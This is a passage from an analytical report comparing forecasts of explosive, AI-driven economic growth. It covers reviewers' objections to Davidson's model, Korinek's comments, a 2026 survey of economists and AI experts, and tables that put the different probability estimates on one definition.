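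Davidson also suggested that the world could grow very fast by catching up with people who are already rich. If everyone consumed as much as someone who spends $1 million a year, output per person would rise about 100-fold. The reviewer replied that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that growth models of AI don't explain how it would fix these problems. Davidson thought AI could at least make up for a shortage of skills. Catch-up growth counts towards GWP, so it could produce 30% growth, but the idea-based models don't provide evidence that it would.

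The reviewer found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a longer period. Appendix G requires only a little more than ten years, so some of the apparent disagreement was about duration. The rest falls under the 25% probability that Davidson gives to an unanticipated bottleneck. Someone persuaded by these arguments to raise that probability to 75% would lower the conditional probability from 60% to 20% (own calculation).

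Another reviewer, also an economist, estimated that if AI could replace people in every task, the chance of explosive growth would be perhaps 20% for productivity but about zero for GWP. One reason the reviewer gave is that richer people work less. If wages rose by 10% a year, a person who started work at 21 would have four times the living standard by 35 and might retire. Davidson answered that this would not reduce output much if robots did the work. The reviewer then asked how many robot servants one family could use.

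The stronger objection is about demand. People want a mixture of goods, so when one becomes cheap they spend a larger share of their income on the others. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year in one half of the economy and 10% in the other, and a 10% fall in the relative price of a good raises relative purchases of it by about 5%. Overall growth starts at 30%, but falls to 17% after ten years and 12% after twenty, as spending moves to the slower half (own calculation). Explosive growth could therefore slow itself down even if AI never reached a technical limit.

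Davidson replied that the average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so billions of people could consume much more before demand became a problem. He added that people might never have enough health, nor competing countries enough military power. The reviewer accepted much of this, and was open to the possibility that productivity could rise 100-fold or 1,000-fold before demand limited it. A 100-fold rise would allow more than 17 years of 30% growth, which is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero, although the reviewer gave no new figure. Another economist, more sympathetic to Davidson, estimated that 30% growth would bring everyone's income to $4 billion a year in about 46 years, and doubted that people could go on wanting more after that. Limited demand therefore seems more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it.

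Korinek, an economist who studies AI, points out in *Comments on GWP Growth* that GWP counts goods that people consume or invest in. Much of what AI systems use, such as energy and server maintenance, counts as an intermediate good and does not add to the total. He compares this to two islands that trade with each other. Technology on the AI island doubles every year, while people on the human island buy some wonderful services, pay more for energy, and see their own output grow modestly. One of his central scenarios is an AI take-off in which measured human output stagnates.

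Davidson's tree has no branch for this scenario. If the scenario had a 40% chance once AI arrived, and nothing else changed, the conditional probability would fall from 60% to 36% (own calculation). AI would still have transformed the world, so this outcome would not be reassuring for a reader who uses the forecast to judge AI's importance.

Korinek would also put some weight on steady growth, some on acceleration, and "some significant weight" on neither relationship holding. He compares growth models to a curve fitted to the size of living things up to the time of the dinosaurs, which would have predicted animals tall enough to touch the moon. Davidson agreed, and revised the report to say that all growth models may leave out something important. This doubt is the reason for his cut from 90% to 80%, and Korinek's wording suggests a larger cut.

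Korinek was less persuaded than Davidson by the objection that many models of steady growth need a parameter with one exact value. He argues that every theory that makes predictions restricts the world in some way, and that a restriction should be judged by whether it is plausible and fits the evidence. Accepting this argument would weaken one of Davidson's reasons for favouring idea-based models, but cutting those models' weight from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the conditional probability only from 60% to 50% (own calculation).

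### What the 2026 survey adds

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast average US growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, both overall and for each scenario of AI progress by 2030. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's forecasts and averaged the curves to get a chance of growth above 10%.

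| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median growth forecast for 2050 | Median if progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7% |

Economists and AI experts expect almost the same progress in AI. They disagree about how rapid progress would affect economic growth, and even the AI experts put the chance of growth above 10% at only about one in ten.

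The economists give the rapid AI scenario a 14% chance and explosive growth (above 10%) in 2050 a 0.9% chance overall. Even if they were sure of rapid progress, they would give explosive growth only a 5% chance. If they kept the 14% but gave explosive growth a 60% chance in that scenario, its overall chance would rise to at least 8% (own calculation). This fits the researchers' finding that disagreement about the long run comes mainly from different views of AI's economic effects.

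Karger and colleagues contrast that finding with Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ on whether transformative AI will arrive. The finding and the argument can both be right about different groups. Many published estimates are low because they are about AI with modest capabilities. The survey's conditional question removes that difference, but respondents still disagree widely.

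The paper reviews several earlier estimates of AI's economic effects. Acemoglu puts AI's near-term contribution to productivity growth at about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel start from the tasks that GPT-4 could perform with supporting software and get 0.5 to 1.3 points. The Wharton Budget Model implies that AI will raise US output by only 3.7% by 2075. These three figures are not forecasts for a world of virtual workers, so they are not evidence that explosive growth would be unlikely in one. In Korinek's 2024 model of an economy with AGI, productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. Growth of 18% would still fail every test of explosive growth that the forecasters here use.

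The economists' forecasts for employment help explain their low growth figures. In the rapid scenario, AI and robots can do most work as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030. Yet the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% in early 2026. Participants were told that the scenario described what AI could do and that adoption might take longer. Most economists therefore seem to be forecasting an economy that still depends on human labour, whereas Davidson's models produce explosive growth in one that does not. Some economists worried that people leaving the workforce would reduce output, a concern that makes sense only if machines do not fully replace them.

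Karger and colleagues report that the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain their forecasts. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. A delay of several decades is a good reason to expect little effect on growth by 2050, but a much weaker reason to expect little by 2100, 70 years after the scenario begins.

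The survey has other limits as evidence about this century. It covers only the United States, and about 3% of the experts invited completed it (own calculation). Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Participants gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so the chance of growth above 10% also depends on the shape of the curves fitted to them. However, the survey asked explicitly about advanced AI, unlike the Christensen survey of 2018, and the answers remained low.

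AI researchers also expect full automation of labour much later than high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives their median date for full automation as 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. The report attributes the gap between the two milestones to the time that economic deployment takes. This can only partly explain it, because the question did not require anyone to use the machines. If explosive growth needs full automation in practice, a median of 2116 puts the chance of meeting that condition this century below 50%. With Davidson's conditional probability of 60%, the headline probability of explosive growth would then be below 30% (own calculation).

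### The figures on one definition

The table converts the published figures to the probability that, given AI that can do nearly all human work, world output will grow by at least 30% a year for about ten years, starting before 2100. The last column assumes an 80% chance that such AI arrives and ignores the possibility of explosive growth without it. The adjustments are this report's own calculations.

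| Source | Published conditional figure | Difference from the common question | Aligned figure | With an 80% chance of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | 65% | Threshold may be as low as 20% | At most 65% | At most 52% |
| Davidson | 60% | Almost none | 60% | 48% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 50% | One year is enough | At most 50% | At most 40% |
| Clancy | 10–20% | Threshold of 20% per person | Below 5–10% | Below 4–8% |
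| Reviewer who stressed demand | About 0% | Almost none | About 0% | About 0% |
| AI experts in Karger and colleagues | 10% for growth above 10% | US only, around 2050 | Below 10% for that period | No figure |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 5% for growth above 10% | US only, around 2050 | Below 5% for that period | No figure |

Clancy puts most of his probability near the low end, so his aligned figure is based on the assumption that more than half of it lies between 20% and 30% growth. The survey groups' aligned figures run only to around 2050, and could be higher if they covered the whole century.

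Alignment widens the gap because it lowers Clancy's range by at least half and leaves Davidson's figure unchanged. The forecasters who expect an explosion have three separate rows but are not fully independent, because Besiroglu co-wrote the Epoch AI paper, which builds on Davidson's report.

### Weights or component probabilities?

Davidson's conditional probability is the chance that AI tends to cause explosive growth, multiplied by the chance that no bottleneck prevents it. The weight on idea-based models affects only the first of these chances. In the reconstruction used earlier, moving that weight from 0 to 1 raises the conditional probability from 33% to 67%. The next table shows what value a single input would need to produce other forecasters' figures, with the rest left at Davidson's values (own calculations).

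| Conditional probability | Weight on idea-based models | Probability of the tendency | Probability of a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (Besiroglu) | 0.95 | 87% | 19% |
| 50% (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.50 | 67% | 38% |
| 15% (middle of Clancy's range) | Impossible | 20% | 81% |
| 5% (illustration for a sceptical economist) | Impossible | 7% | 94% |

Differing weights on growth theories could explain the whole spread among Besiroglu, Davidson and Epoch AI, but not the gap between these forecasters and the sceptics. An economist who completely rejected idea-based models but shared Davidson's other views would still publish a probability of 33%, about twice the middle of Clancy's range. To reach 15%, that economist would need a much lower component probability, either because AI leaves bottlenecks in place or because all the models fail together.

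The reconstruction partly favours this result because it assumes a one-half probability of explosive growth under the rival theories. If that probability were zero, a weight of 0.2 on idea-based models would be enough to reach 15%. But Clancy uses an idea-based model to make his case, and the economists in the survey do not mainly appeal to a rival theory of growth. They mention slow adoption, scarce inputs and the absence of a precedent.

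Clancy's distrust of models and doubts about AI are partly the same belief. Clancy reasons that if intelligence could accurately forecast what happens in a world transformed by new technology, then AI with far more intelligence could remake that world. If intelligence cannot forecast that far ahead, AI will also achieve less than its supporters expect. A forecaster who agrees would have to lower both the probability of the tendency and the chance that AI overcomes its bottlenecks. Halving both reduces Davidson's 60% to 15% (own calculation), which is in the middle of Clancy's range and doesn't require an extreme value for either.
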